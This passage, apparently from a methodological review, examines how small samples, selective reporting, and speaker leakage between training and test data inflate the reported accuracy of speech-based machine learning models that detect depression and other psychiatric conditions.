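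Reviewers also disagree about how to treat missing information. Maran and colleagues usually did not lower a study's rating for it. This seems reasonable for the index test, because software calculates the same pitch whether or not the researcher knows the diagnosis. It is harder to justify when a study doesn't report the time between recording and assessment. Someone who was depressed when they filled in a questionnaire may have recovered by the time they are recorded, so a long gap could make the label wrong.

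Zhang and colleagues' review of psychosis risk gives the most favourable assessment of its studies. The JBI checklist they used includes questions about clear inclusion criteria, valid measurements, confounders (other differences between the groups that could explain a result) and suitable statistics. It has no separate question about sample size or about keeping test participants out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues named small samples and uncontrolled confounders, such as antipsychotic medication, as the most common limitations, but still rated 13 of the 15 studies as high quality. They also considered cross-validation appropriate for samples of this size. The 15 studies include the one that reported 100 per cent accuracy in 34 people.

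The JBI checklist is also a poor match for some of the claims. It is for cross-sectional studies, but three of the 15 studies tested whether language could predict later psychosis. PROBAST would have suited those three better, and would probably have rated them at high risk of bias because so few participants developed psychosis. The "high quality" rating is therefore better evidence of careful clinical assessment than of accurate prediction.

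### Readiness for the clinic

Muntean-Codrea and colleagues did not rate risk of bias. They asked how close each model was to clinical use, and checked 37 evaluations against five indicators:

- Sample size: fewer than 100 participants, 100 to 1,000, or more than 1,000.
- External validation: testing on an independently collected dataset.
- Prospective data collection: recording speech and assessing participants at the same time, under a plan made in advance, instead of using archived recordings.
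- Real-world evaluation: testing in an active clinical or community setting.
- Explainability: using a method that shows which features influenced the model's decisions.

Muntean-Codrea and colleagues rated an evaluation as low readiness if it had fewer than 100 participants, no external validation and no real-world testing. Doing better on any one of these raised the rating to moderate. High readiness required external validation and either a sample above 1,000, prospective data collection or real-world testing. Explainability did not affect the rating, because they reasoned that a model without external validation is not ready for use however well people understand it.

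Of the 37 evaluations, nine (24 per cent) had low readiness, 24 (65 per cent) moderate and four (11 per cent) high. None met all five indicators. Real-world testing was the least common, with three evaluations including it, while 14 used prospective data collection and 16 had some form of explainability.

Twelve of the 24 evaluations rated "moderate" qualified only because they had between 100 and 1,000 participants. A laboratory study of 100 people, tested only on its own data, is rated moderate but would be rated low with 99. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues describe the size limits as practical approximations that do not account for how many participants were ill or how complex the model was.

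The four evaluations with high readiness come from three studies. In the strongest, a study of older adults, researchers tested their model on an independent clinical group, using smartphone recordings made in outpatient clinics and at home, and analysed which features mattered. The study met every indicator except, apparently, sample size. But even this study provides weaker evidence than a trial of a finished product. "Prospective" refers only to how researchers collected the data, and none of the 37 evaluations ran a finished model on new patients before anyone knew their diagnoses.

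Nobody has tested whether the framework's categories predict success in clinics. The two reviewers did not measure how often they agreed, although deciding what counts as "real-world" takes judgement. They also registered their protocol after searching the literature, so readers cannot confirm from the registration that they chose the indicators beforehand.

The strict entry rules also affect the results. Besides assessment by clinicians, Muntean-Codrea and colleagues required at least 50 participants and no speaker leakage, and they excluded 32 evaluations for dividing data by segment. The 24 per cent with low readiness is therefore a share of the better studies, and the figure for the whole field would probably be higher. The invented clinic study would have been excluded, but it would have been rated moderate if its researchers had kept each person's segments together.

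### Whether anyone could repeat the work

Danylenko and Unold examined 66 papers on predicting depression severity from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, using speech, text, facial measurements or a combination. They checked whether a reader could rebuild each model from the published description, using five criteria adapted from CLAIM, a checklist for artificial intelligence in medical imaging. Each paper had to explain how its authors prepared the data, divided it into sets, built the model, trained it and chose the final version.

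Sixty-one of the 66 papers (92.4 per cent) failed at least one of the five criteria. Forty-seven failed at least two, 28 at least three, 11 at least four and six all five, an average of 2.3 failures per paper. Public code could have filled some of the gaps, but only ten papers (15.2 per cent) had it. Eight papers did not make clear whether their results came from the tuning data or the test data.

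These results contrast with Maran and colleagues' finding that all 105 of their studies described their models thoroughly. The two reviews covered different papers and applied different standards. A paper can describe a neural network in detail and still omit how long it was trained or how the final version was chosen, which other researchers need to know to repeat the work. Danylenko and Unold acknowledge that their criteria are stricter than common practice in the field.

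A well-documented study can still be unsound. All five papers that passed used the official division of the interviews, so none had speaker leakage, but three included Ellie's telltale prompts in the model's input. Only two repeated their experiments, and only one published its code. None reported R², the share of the variation in depression scores that a model explains, which would show whether it does better than giving everyone the average score.

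Poor documentation also limits every other assessment in this section, because reviewers can only judge what a paper reports. Danylenko and Unold found speaker leakage in six papers and could not tell whether 16 more had it. Leakage could therefore affect anywhere from 9 to 33 per cent of the papers.

### Do the checklists catch leakage?

Maran and colleagues judged the division into training, validation and test sets adequate in 91.4 per cent of studies (96 of 105). Their checklist question is about the "breakdown" of the sets, which a reviewer could take to mean their proportions. The invented study would then pass, because 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing is an ordinary split.

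The 91.4 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the finding that reviewers could not confirm data preparation in at least 93 per cent of studies. Data preparation includes cutting recordings into segments, and leakage typically arises when researchers do this before dividing the data. If a paper does not state the order of these steps, a reviewer cannot be sure that the division was sound.

The 25 studies in Liu and colleagues' review provide the most direct test, because two teams assessed them. Liu and colleagues gave them an average score of 3.3 out of 4. Sha and colleagues later found leakage, or a high risk of it, in 12 of them, although they inferred this from indirect signs in about four cases. Even without those four, almost a third of the studies had a fault that can inflate accuracy, despite the high average score. Liu and colleagues noted that every DAIC-WOZ study in their review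 had separate training and test sets, which they saw as protection against overfitting, but they did not report whether the same people appeared in both sets.

QUADAS-2 has no question about that, so Liu and colleagues could follow the checklist correctly and still miss the problem. Sha and colleagues make a similar criticism of assessment methods in general. They say these methods were developed for traditional statistical studies and often overlook leakage.

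It is less clear how many leaks Maran and colleagues missed. Only nine of their 105 studies failed the question about dividing the data, a far lower rate than Sha and colleagues found. The two reviews share only some studies, though, and Maran and colleagues included many older and simpler models, among which leakage may be less common. The low failure rate is only weak evidence of this, because the reviewers could confirm little about how the data were prepared.

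Even reviewers who look specifically for leakage can miss it. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded studies that divided data by segment, and two of them independently checked each full article, but they still included one such evaluation. They found the mistake only after peer review of their own paper led them to re-examine how every study had divided its data.

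## How far can a small sample mislead?

If two research teams follow the same protocol and each test a model on about two dozen people it was not trained on, chance alone can put their published accuracies 20 points apart. When researchers try many models and report the one that did best, this chance variation biases the reported accuracy upward.

### How many people the studies include

The 68 studies that Uy and colleagues mapped had a median sample of 104 people, with a range of 5 to 14,898. Fifteen had fewer than 50 participants and only six had 1,000 or more. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found a median of 118 across 37 evaluations, but they excluded samples of fewer than 50, so the median for the whole field is probably lower. Three of their evaluations had more than 1,000 people, and two of those used the same dataset, CONVERGE, which has 7,959 speakers.

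These sample sizes include the people whose recordings trained the model. If a study with 118 participants sets aside a fifth of them for testing, the test group has 24 people. If half of those have the disorder, sensitivity is calculated from 12 people, and each missed patient lowers it by about eight percentage points.

### The margin of error

If a model classifies a share p of n test participants correctly, the standard error of that share is

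√(p × (1 − p) / n),

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. The official test set of E-DAIC has 56 people. For an accuracy of 80 per cent the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 56) = 0.053, so the interval is roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

Sensitivity is much less certain than accuracy because it is calculated only from the participants who are ill. In E-DAIC as a whole, 86 of 275 people (31 per cent) are classed as depressed, which suggests about 17 in the test set. The table gives the margins for 80 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent sensitivity when 31 per cent of those tested are ill.

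| People tested | Of whom ill | Margin on accuracy | Margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | ±16 points | ±30 points |
| 56 | 17 | ±10 points | ±19 points |
| 200 | 62 | ±6 points | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 310 | ±2 points | ±4 points |

Youden's J is affected by errors in both sensitivity and specificity. If both are 0.80 on the 56 test speakers, J is 0.60, with an interval from about 0.37 to 0.83. That range includes values for both a weak test and a very good one.

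Researchers have seen this spread in real data. In *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019), a team repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from a collection of brain scans and trained models to recognise major depression, using 48 versions of the analysis. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy ranged from 51 to 79 per cent on test sets of 100 people, and from 35 to 95 per cent on test sets of 20. Both ranges centre on 65 per cent, so a study with a small test set could report 95 per cent accuracy even though the models were no better on average.

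The closest equivalent for speech is an experiment at Ellipsis Health, which develops voice-based mental health software. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) used about 65,000 spoken answers, averaging 80 seconds each, from people who had also filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. They trained one model on transcripts and another on sound, with training sets of 200 to 51,000 answers and test sets of 200 to 7,000. For each of the 30 combinations, they drew five training sets and five test sets at random, giving 25 AUCs whose spread they could measure.

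Test sets of fewer than 1,000 answers gave noisy results, even when the training set was large. With 20,000 training answers, keeping the AUC within 2.5 per cent of its average (roughly 0.68 to 0.72 for an average of 0.70) required a test set of 1,000 answers for the transcript model and 5,000 for the acoustic model. With 2,000 training answers, the transcript model needed 7,000 test answers, and no available test set was large enough for the acoustic model. With 500 or fewer, the size of most data sets in this field, none was large enough for either model. Some of the AUCs from small samples overlapped with those expected from guessing.

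The true spread is probably wider, because Rutowski and colleagues tuned every model on a fixed set of 7,000 answers, which a small study would not have. They also counted answers rather than people, but 1,000 answers drawn at random from their 1,499 test speakers would come from roughly 700 people, so a team cannot meet the requirement by cutting 50 interviews into 20 pieces each. In separate experiments, they needed at least 200 answers in the smaller class, usually the depressed one. The company has not released the recordings, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same data.

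### More features than people

Small training sets cause a different problem, because speech researchers commonly calculate hundreds or thousands of features from each recording but have only tens or hundreds of patients. A linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds them up, can almost always find weights that classify 80 people perfectly from 88 features, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the model can detect depression.

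Berisha and colleagues explain the problem using "blind spots", combinations of features that no one in the training data has. If a study sorts people only into "high" and "low" on each feature, two features give four combinations and ten give 1,024. A sample of 118 people can cover at most 118 of those, which leaves at least 906 empty. Two models can give the same results for everyone in the sample but different results for most people with the missing combinations, and the researchers have no data to choose between them. Some combinations may never occur in real speakers, so missing them does no harm, but researchers usually cannot know this before they use the model on new people.

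Many teams respond by keeping only the features that differ most between the ill and healthy groups. This helps only if they choose them without using the test participants' data. Suppose a team measures 1,000 features that are pure noise in 100 people, half of them ill. It picks the ten features with the largest differences between the groups, then runs cross-validation on the same 100 people. By chance, each of the ten will differ by about 0.58 standard deviations. Because everyone in the sample helped to determine which features were chosen, cross-validation will show an accuracy of about 80 per cent, although the model would be right only half the time on new people.

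A rough rule, used by reviewers of depression models for cancer survivors, is that a study needs 20 ill participants for each feature. By that rule, a standard set of 88 acoustic features would require 1,760 people with depression. A study of the median size in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review, with half its participants ill, could support two or three features. Pretrained networks need fewer participants than the rule implies because they have already learned to represent speech or text from large unlabelled collections. Differences in pretraining may explain why Rutowski and colleagues' transcript model, pretrained on 80 gigabytes of text, began to improve with 2,000 training answers, while their acoustic model, pretrained on 1,000 hours of speech, needed 20,000.

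### Choosing the winner

Picking the best of ten equally good models can add about 11 points to the apparent accuracy when the test set has 40 people, as in the earlier example, and the effect grows with more models. If 96 models would each be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and their scores varied independently, the best of them would on average score about 85 per cent on 56 people and about 74 per cent on 1,000. Models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but researchers usually train more than 96. For *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, a study of hospital patients, the researchers trained more than 500 models for each of five ways of splitting the data, on a sample they call relatively small.

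A small test set misleads more when researchers look at the test result, adjust the model and test again. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) cites theoretical work in which the inflation in measured performance grows in proportion to √(t / n), where t is the number of times a team has used the test set and n is its size. A team that uses its test set four times as often needs four times as many test participants to keep the inflation the same. Reuse also includes adopting a method because it scored well on DAIC-WOZ in someone else's paper, then testing it on DAIC-WOZ.

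In Ishikawa and Duke's ranking experiment, described earlier, the model that won E-DAIC's official test came first in only 32.3 per cent of simulated repeats, so a win on a small test set is weak evidence that a model is the best. Cross-validation and the official test disagreed about which model was better in 25.4 per cent of pairs among the 96 models, where chance would give 50 per cent. The median model moved 15.5 places between the two rankings.

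Each simulated repeat is a bootstrap resample. The software draws 56 times at random from the 56 test speakers, returning each person to the pool before the next draw. A typical resample includes about 36 of the original speakers, some two or three times, and omits the other 20. The software then rescores all 96 models on the resample, using their existing predictions, and ranks them again.

A smaller example shows why the winner changes so easily. Suppose that model A classifies 45 of the 56 people correctly and model B classifies 43 correctly. They disagree about ten people, and A is right about six of those and B about four, so A's lead depends entirely on these ten. B ties with A or beats it whenever a resample draws B's four people at least as often in total as A's six, which happens in about a third of resamples.

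A bootstrap resamples only the people in the test set, so if the 56 test speakers happen to be unusual, every resample will be unusual in the same way. Ishikawa and Duke note that E-DAIC's official training and test groups differ from each other, so some of the disagreement between their two rankings comes from that difference and would remain even if both groups were larger. The bootstrap also keeps the trained models fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on other people.

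### Lucky splits and single runs

A classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on chance in how speakers are divided between the training and test sets. Sha and colleagues tested a simple classifier that labels a person by majority vote among the five most similar recordings in the training set. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 over 50 random seeds. The classifier has no random starting point, but each seed also changed the division of speakers, so the 26-point spread must come from that division. A researcher who ran the classifier only once could have reported either a useless model or a promising one.

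The margins of error calculated above predict this kind of spread fairly well. Sha and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to detect depression in a set of North American clinic recordings that included about 100 depressed people. Each test group held a fifth of the participants, including about 20 of the depressed ones. For a sensitivity near 0.5, the formula gives a standard error of 0.11 with 20 people. Across the random splits, sensitivity averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The model's J averaged only 0.08, also with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about one split in 40 would produce a J of 0.28 or more from a model barely better than guessing.

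Most papers give readers no way to detect such luck. Danylenko and Unold found that 54 of 66 papers on DAIC-WOZ (81.8 per cent) relied on a single run. In their own experiment, they trained a model on the sound of the interviews, kept each participant on one side of the split, and repeated the process 25 times. On the validation groups, its predictions of the PHQ-8 score were wrong by 4.98 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.57 between runs. The model was worse than one that gives everyone the average score. Yet if the runs follow a bell curve, about one in 60 would have an error of 3.76 points or less, the best validation result among the five papers that Danylenko and Unold considered adequately documented. The paper with that result also fed Ellie's prompts to its model, so luck may not be the explanation, but a single run could not rule it out.

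Only 30.3 per cent of the papers reported results on a held-out test set. Omitting a test set and reporting only one run make each other worse. If a team tunes its model on 35 validation interviews, stops training when the validation score peaks, and reports that peak from one run, the score is partly due to a lucky stopping point, and the run itself may also have been lucky.

Repeating the experiment with many seeds and reporting the average evens out chance differences between data splits. But every split reuses the same participants, so the average still depends on who was recruited, even with a hundred seeds on a sample of 118 people. The spread between seeds therefore does not fully measure how uncertain the average is.

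### Why reported accuracy falls as studies grow

If small studies produce inflated results and large ones don't, reported accuracy should fall as samples grow. Berisha and colleagues looked for this pattern in research that uses speech to detect dementia, first in their 2021 paper and then more formally in Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* For the second paper they took 59 classifiers from three systematic reviews and fitted a line to reported accuracy against the logarithm of sample size:

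accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size),

with a further 0.09 subtracted when the task was to recognise milder or other cognitive impairment instead of Alzheimer's disease. The slope was clearly different from zero (p < 0.001). They do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the default in most statistical software, the line predicts 86 per cent accuracy for an Alzheimer's study with 50 people and 77 per cent for one with 500.

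As a model learns from more people, its accuracy should rise or at worst stay the same, following a learning curve that approaches a ceiling. Berisha and colleagues propose two reasons why reported accuracy instead falls as studies get larger. Small studies overfit more because researchers choose features and settings using the same few people they test on. Results from small studies also vary more, and teams that get high accuracy by chance are more likely to publish.

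Saidi and colleagues later turned this explanation into a model that can be fitted to published results. In the model, reported accuracy is the sum of a true learning curve, an upward bias from overfitting, and random error, and teams publish only results above some threshold. The bias and the random error both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The table uses one set of values from their simulations and adds the assumption that teams publish the better half of their results.

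| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Added by overfitting | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Added by publishing only the better half | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Average published accuracy | 83.7% | 80.0% |

The larger studies have better models and worse published results.

Fitting the model in reverse gives an estimate of the ceiling that a field would reach with unlimited data. Saidi and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 73 per cent (interval 70 to 81) for telling people with schizophrenia from healthy people by brain scan. A later study with 1,100 people reported 80 per cent, just inside the interval. The result of a very large Alzheimer's study also fell inside the interval for that field, but an autism study with 1,026 people reported 75 per cent, below the estimated ceiling of 87 per cent (80 to 93). Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism model had room to improve,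 but the correction may also have removed too little of the optimism. They acknowledge that the true ceiling is unknown in all of these fields, so nobody can check the estimates directly.

Opinion on the cause has shifted a little since 2022. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Berisha co-wrote, gives leakage between training and test data and researchers' freedom in how they analyse their data as the main explanations. *Revealing Confounding Biases* (Goria, Polle and colleagues, 2024) extends the concern about small studies to depression and warns that a single overall score can also mislead.

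Small studies often recruit clear-cut patients and healthy volunteers at one site, whereas large ones tend to include several sites, milder cases and worse recordings. Part of the decline could therefore have a less damning explanation, that the larger studies involve a harder task. If so, the small studies' figures would be right for the people they tested but would not generalise to others.

The evidence that accuracy falls as samples grow is weaker for psychiatric speech research than for dementia. Berisha and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 brain-scan studies in which accuracy fell as sample size grew for several conditions, including schizophrenia and major depression. But Maran and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues each tested whether sample size predicted the results of speech and language models for depression, and neither team found a significant relation. However, a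 large share of the depression studies use the same 189 interviews, so their sample sizes hardly vary, and a trend would be difficult to see even if all of their results were inflated.

### What better methods can repair

Nested cross-validation deals with the bias from choosing among models. Suppose a team has 118 people and 96 candidate models. It sets aside one-fifth of the people, runs an ordinary five-fold cross-validation of all 96 candidates on the rest, retrains the best one on all of the rest, and tests it once on the fifth it set aside. It then repeats the process for each of the other four fifths. This takes 2,400 training runs to choose the models and five more to train the winners, which is quick for a small classifier and slow for a large neural network. In each round, the people used for the final test have no influence on the choice of model. The choice may differ between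 rounds, so the final figure measures the team's procedure for choosing a model, not any single model.

Testing every participant once makes better use of scarce patients. Ishikawa and Duke did this with E-DAIC, leaving out one participant at a time and making every selection on the other 274. Their best model combined interview transcripts with a depression estimate from a separate large language model. It correctly identified 54 of the 86 depressed people and 155 of the 189 others, for a macro-F1 of 0.723 and a Youden's J of 0.45. With 86 depressed people, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 23 for the 17 or so in the official test set.

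Nested cross-validation cannot correct for decisions that researchers make outside the procedure. The 0.723 is the highest of three results that Ishikawa and Duke tabulate (the others are 0.621 and 0.686), and they also tried adding sound and video. If a team looks at its nested result, changes the candidate models and reruns the procedure, the bias returns. The method also does not affect which teams publish or reduce the margin of error. With 118 people, an accuracy of 80 per cent still has a margin of error of seven points either way.

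Researchers can limit the margin of error by calculating the sample size before they recruit. To estimate a sensitivity of 80 per cent to within five percentage points, a study needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 ill people in the test set, close to the 200 answers from depressed speakers that Rutowski and colleagues found necessary. If 31 per cent of participants are ill, as in E-DAIC, the test set needs about 790 people. If researchers screen the general population, where 5.7 per cent of adults have depression, it needs about 4,300. These figures cover only the test set, and halving the margin would quadruple them.

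Berisha and colleagues advise researchers with only tens of participants to build and check measures of particular speech behaviours instead of training models on broad diagnoses. Researchers can determine the correct values for these measures from the recordings themselves and collect much of the data from healthy volunteers. Berisha and colleagues also recommend using few features and checking that each one stays stable from day to day in people whose condition has not changed. Their 2021 paper cites a study in which most of the common speech features failed that check, even with the same device in the same place. Cross-validation on recordings from a single day cannot reveal this instability.

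The formulas also assume that the test participants are a random sample of the people the model will be used on. If the participants are all volunteers from one city, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate only for volunteers from that city. Berisha and colleagues mention an analysis of the data behind digital health models in the United States, which found that 71 per cent of the data came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and none came from 34 states.

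## How does information about the test speakers leak into training?

Leakage occurs when information about the test participants reaches the model while researchers are building it. Speech research is prone to leakage because one person can supply hundreds of segments. It happens when researchers randomly split segments, rather than people, between the training and test sets, when they prepare features using everyone's data, or when they tune a model on the same data that later supplies the published score. Recruiting more people makes a result more precise but does not correct leakage.

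### Splitting segments instead of people

In a hypothetical study, researchers record ten speakers, five of them depressed. They cut each recording into 40 segments and measure only the average pitch of each one. Every segment's average is within 1 Hz of the speaker's usual pitch. The classifier gives each test segment the label of the training segment with the closest pitch.

| Speaker | Usual pitch | Depressed? | Prediction if the speaker is new | Correct? |
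|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 Hz | No | Depressed | No |
| 2 | 111 Hz | Yes | Not depressed | No |
| 3 | 119 Hz | No | Depressed | No |
| 4 | 134 Hz | Yes | Depressed | Yes |
| 5 | 142 Hz | Yes | Depressed | Yes |
| 6 | 150 Hz | Yes | Depressed | Yes |
| 7 | 163 Hz | No | Not depressed | Yes |
| 8 | 171 Hz | No | Not depressed | Yes |
| 9 | 187 Hz | No | Depressed | No |
| 10 | 195 Hz | Yes | Not depressed | No |

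The depressed speakers average 146 Hz and the others 148 Hz, so pitch is almost useless for detecting depression in this group. Suppose the researchers shuffle all 400 segments and train on a random 80 per cent. Each speaker then has about 32 training segments and eight test segments. Every test segment is within 2 Hz of a training segment from the same speaker and at least 6 Hz from everyone else's, so its closest match is always from the same speaker. The classifier copies that match's label and is right every time. It would be right even if the researchers had assigned each speaker's label by tossing a coin.

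The last two columns show the results when the researchers test each speaker after training on the other nine. The classifier now copies the label of whoever sounds most similar, and it is right for five of the ten speakers, the same as guessing.

Random splitting makes this overlap almost certain. The chance that all 40 of one speaker's segments land in the training set is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Real speakers' pitch varies by much more than 1 Hz, but models use dozens of acoustic features or embeddings with hundreds of numbers, which together identify a voice far better than pitch alone.

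Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a similar example with four people's walking speeds and Parkinson's disease. They also ran a simulation to find out when the problem is worst. Each simulated measurement was a sum:

measurement = a × disease + b × person + c × recording + noise.

The term with b makes people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, and the term with c makes one person's recordings differ. Saeb and colleagues varied b and c, simulated 4 to 32 people with 100 recordings each, and tested every model on ten new simulated people to find its true error. Splitting by person gave an error close to the true one, while splitting by recording gave one that was far too low. With few people, raising b made it much harder to classify new people but hardly changed the error from splitting by recording, because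 the model had already trained on recordings from nearly everyone. The gap between that error and the true one shrank as the number of people grew, since individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group. Leakage therefore distorts results most in small studies, which are also the most affected by chance.

Researchers can cut speech into segments without leaking information about the test speakers if they first assign each person to either the training set or the test set. Five of the 37 evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues accepted did this. In those five, the models classified segments, and a majority vote across each person's segments decided that person's label.

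### Preparing features with everyone's data

Researchers usually rescale each feature before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these statistics from all participants, the test speakers slightly influence the training data. Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, measured this effect separately from speaker leakage. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of English and Mandarin interviews, and including the test data in the rescaling changed the F1 score for the depressed group by less than 0.001. An average over thousands of segments changes little when a few more people are added, and the calculation does not use diagnoses.

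Choosing features is much riskier when researchers use the diagnoses to do it. The earlier example showed that this can produce an accuracy of 80 per cent from 1,000 noise features. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found an even larger effect in real data, although the disease was Parkinson's and the data were blood tests. They had 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each of 59 people. The AUC was 0.711 when they used only each training group to pick the measurements that best separated patients from controls, but 0.998 when they used all 59 people before splitting. Choosing the measurements that varied most, without using the diagnoses, had no such effect.

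The number of candidate features probably explains much of this jump. A team that starts with 88 acoustic features has far fewer chances to find accidental matches than one that starts with 22,277. But some speech studies, including the PTSD study described earlier with an AUC of 0.954, start with tens of thousands of features, and for them the order of the steps could matter a great deal. Splitting the data by person does not prevent this leak, because data from people who appear only in the test set can still have been used to choose the features.

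### Tuning on the data that supplies the score

Researchers commonly stop training a neural network when its error on the validation set is lowest. Publishing that error overstates the model's accuracy, because the error is low partly by chance. The same problem arises with any other setting they choose by comparing validation scores. Saeb and colleagues report that researchers often make the mistake of choosing settings that minimise the error over the whole dataset.

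Information about the test speakers can leak into training even when no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Saeb's team call the implicit reuse of test data the most important problem with splitting by person, because the developers have seen the test speakers' data even if the algorithm was not trained on them.

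*Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) uses a clean procedure. It keeps all of a person's clips in the same set, uses the validation set only to choose which version of a model to keep, and scores each configuration once on the test set.

### The same models with and without overlap

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on speaker leakage in depression research. The experiment changed only which speakers were in the training data, because published studies with and without leakage also differ in other ways, which makes comparing them unreliable.

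The study used the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, removed the interviewer's speech, and joined every five consecutive utterances by a participant into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments. It then set aside 38 speakers at random, with 1,428 segments, and split each speaker's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in total, was the test set for every experiment. The other half was available for training.

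Training set A had 5,117 segments, all from the 151 speakers who were not in the test. In training set B, 714 of those segments (14 per cent) were replaced with segments from the test speakers. The test was the same for both versions of each model.

Yeh and colleagues trained three types of model. Two used Wav2Vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, one with a simple classifier on top and the other with SLS, a method that combines information from all the network's layers. The third combined XLS-R, a multilingual relative of Wav2Vec 2.0, with a standard set of acoustic features. They trained each type both with the pretrained network frozen and with it fine-tuned, so that its weights could also change.

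They also tried adversarial training, which is meant to remove speaker identity from a model. A second classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the model's internal numbers, and training adjusts those numbers so that this classifier fails while the depression classifier still succeeds. The table shows accuracy at classifying segments as depressed or not. The last column is the share of test segments whose speaker the model could identify when trained on set B. Guessing would give 2.6 per cent.

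| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy, new speakers (A) | Accuracy, overlapping speakers (B) | Speaker identified (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | No | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| Wav2Vec, frozen | Yes | 57.6% | 75.9% | 93.8% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | No | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | Yes | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| Wav2Vec with SLS, frozen | No | 64.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
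| Wav2Vec with SLS, frozen | Yes | 55.9% | 79.6% | 89.4% |
| Wav2Vec with SLS, fine-tuned | No | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Wav2Vec with SLS, fine-tuned | Yes | 66.6% | 96.5% | 88.7% |
| XLS-R with acoustic features, frozen | No | 57.3% | 62.3% | 8.3% |
| XLS-R with acoustic features, frozen | Yes | 59.4% | 67.1% | 6.2% |
| XLS-R with acoustic features, fine-tuned | No | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |
| XLS-R with acoustic features, fine-tuned | Yes | 54.8% | 54.8% | 10.4% |

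The fine-tuned Wav2Vec model was 97.65 per cent accurate when its training data included the test speakers and 58.74 per cent accurate when it did not. The second figure is only about four percentage points higher than the 54.8 per cent a model would get by giving every segment the same label. This baseline comes from the model in the last row, which has identical scores in both conditions. Its accuracy and F1 score are exactly what a model would get by giving all 714 segments the same label, if 391 of them belonged to that class.

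Adversarial training did little to improve accuracy on new speakers, raising it in three of the six comparisons, by at most 3.6 points, and lowering it in the other three. It also did not reliably hide speakers' identities. After adversarial training, the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model still identified the speaker of two-thirds of the segments and kept 94.8 per cent accuracy on speakers who also appeared in the training data.

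The eight Wav2Vec models identified speakers well and gained an average of 26 points from the overlap, whereas the four XLS-R models identified speakers poorly and gained an average of five. This fits the explanation that the gains come from recognising people, but it doesn't prove it, because the XLS-R models also learned less from the training data, and a model that learns little gains little from leakage.

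Yeh and colleagues also divided the speakers only once, and the test set had only 38 of them. If a model tends to get all of a person's segments right or all of them wrong, the margin of error on an accuracy of 58.7 per cent is about 16 points either way. The researchers scored segments separately and did not combine them into one decision per person. Since each participant gave a single interview, the two halves of a speaker's segments share a room, a microphone and a day, so the models may have partly matched the recording instead of the voice. These limits could not plausibly explain a gap of 39 points on the same test segments, but they make the accuracy on new speakers very uncertain. The best model reached 70.3 per cent on them, so there may be a real signal.

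### How much the effect varies

Pattanayak and colleagues found a similarly large effect in two languages. When segments from the same speaker could appear in both the training and test sets, F1 for the depressed group rose from 0.628 to 0.856 in Mandarin and from 0.481 to 0.747 in English. AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.933 in Mandarin and from 0.643 to 0.888 in English. Their three-second segments overlapped by half, so a random split also put some of the same audio in both sets. The increase therefore reflects both recognition of speakers' voices and duplicated audio.

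The scores without leakage are unstable too, since the test sets had only 10 Mandarin and 23 English speakers. Elsewhere in the paper, the same type of classifier, using embeddings from the same layer of the network, has a leak-free F1 of 0.463 in Mandarin and 0.638 in English. These scores differ from the leak-free scores above by about 0.16, which is more than half the size of the leakage effect. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but its exact size remains uncertain.

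In an experiment by Sha and colleagues, the effect looked small. They used the classifier described earlier, which assigns each label by a vote among the five most similar training recordings. They took one reading of the same passage from each person, cut it in half and averaged the sound spectrum over each half. They then trained the classifier on first halves and tested it on second halves. The training data excluded the first halves of the people being tested in one condition and included them in the other. The figures are averages over 50 random seeds.

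| | Different people | Same people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Youden's J | 0.11 | 0.28 |

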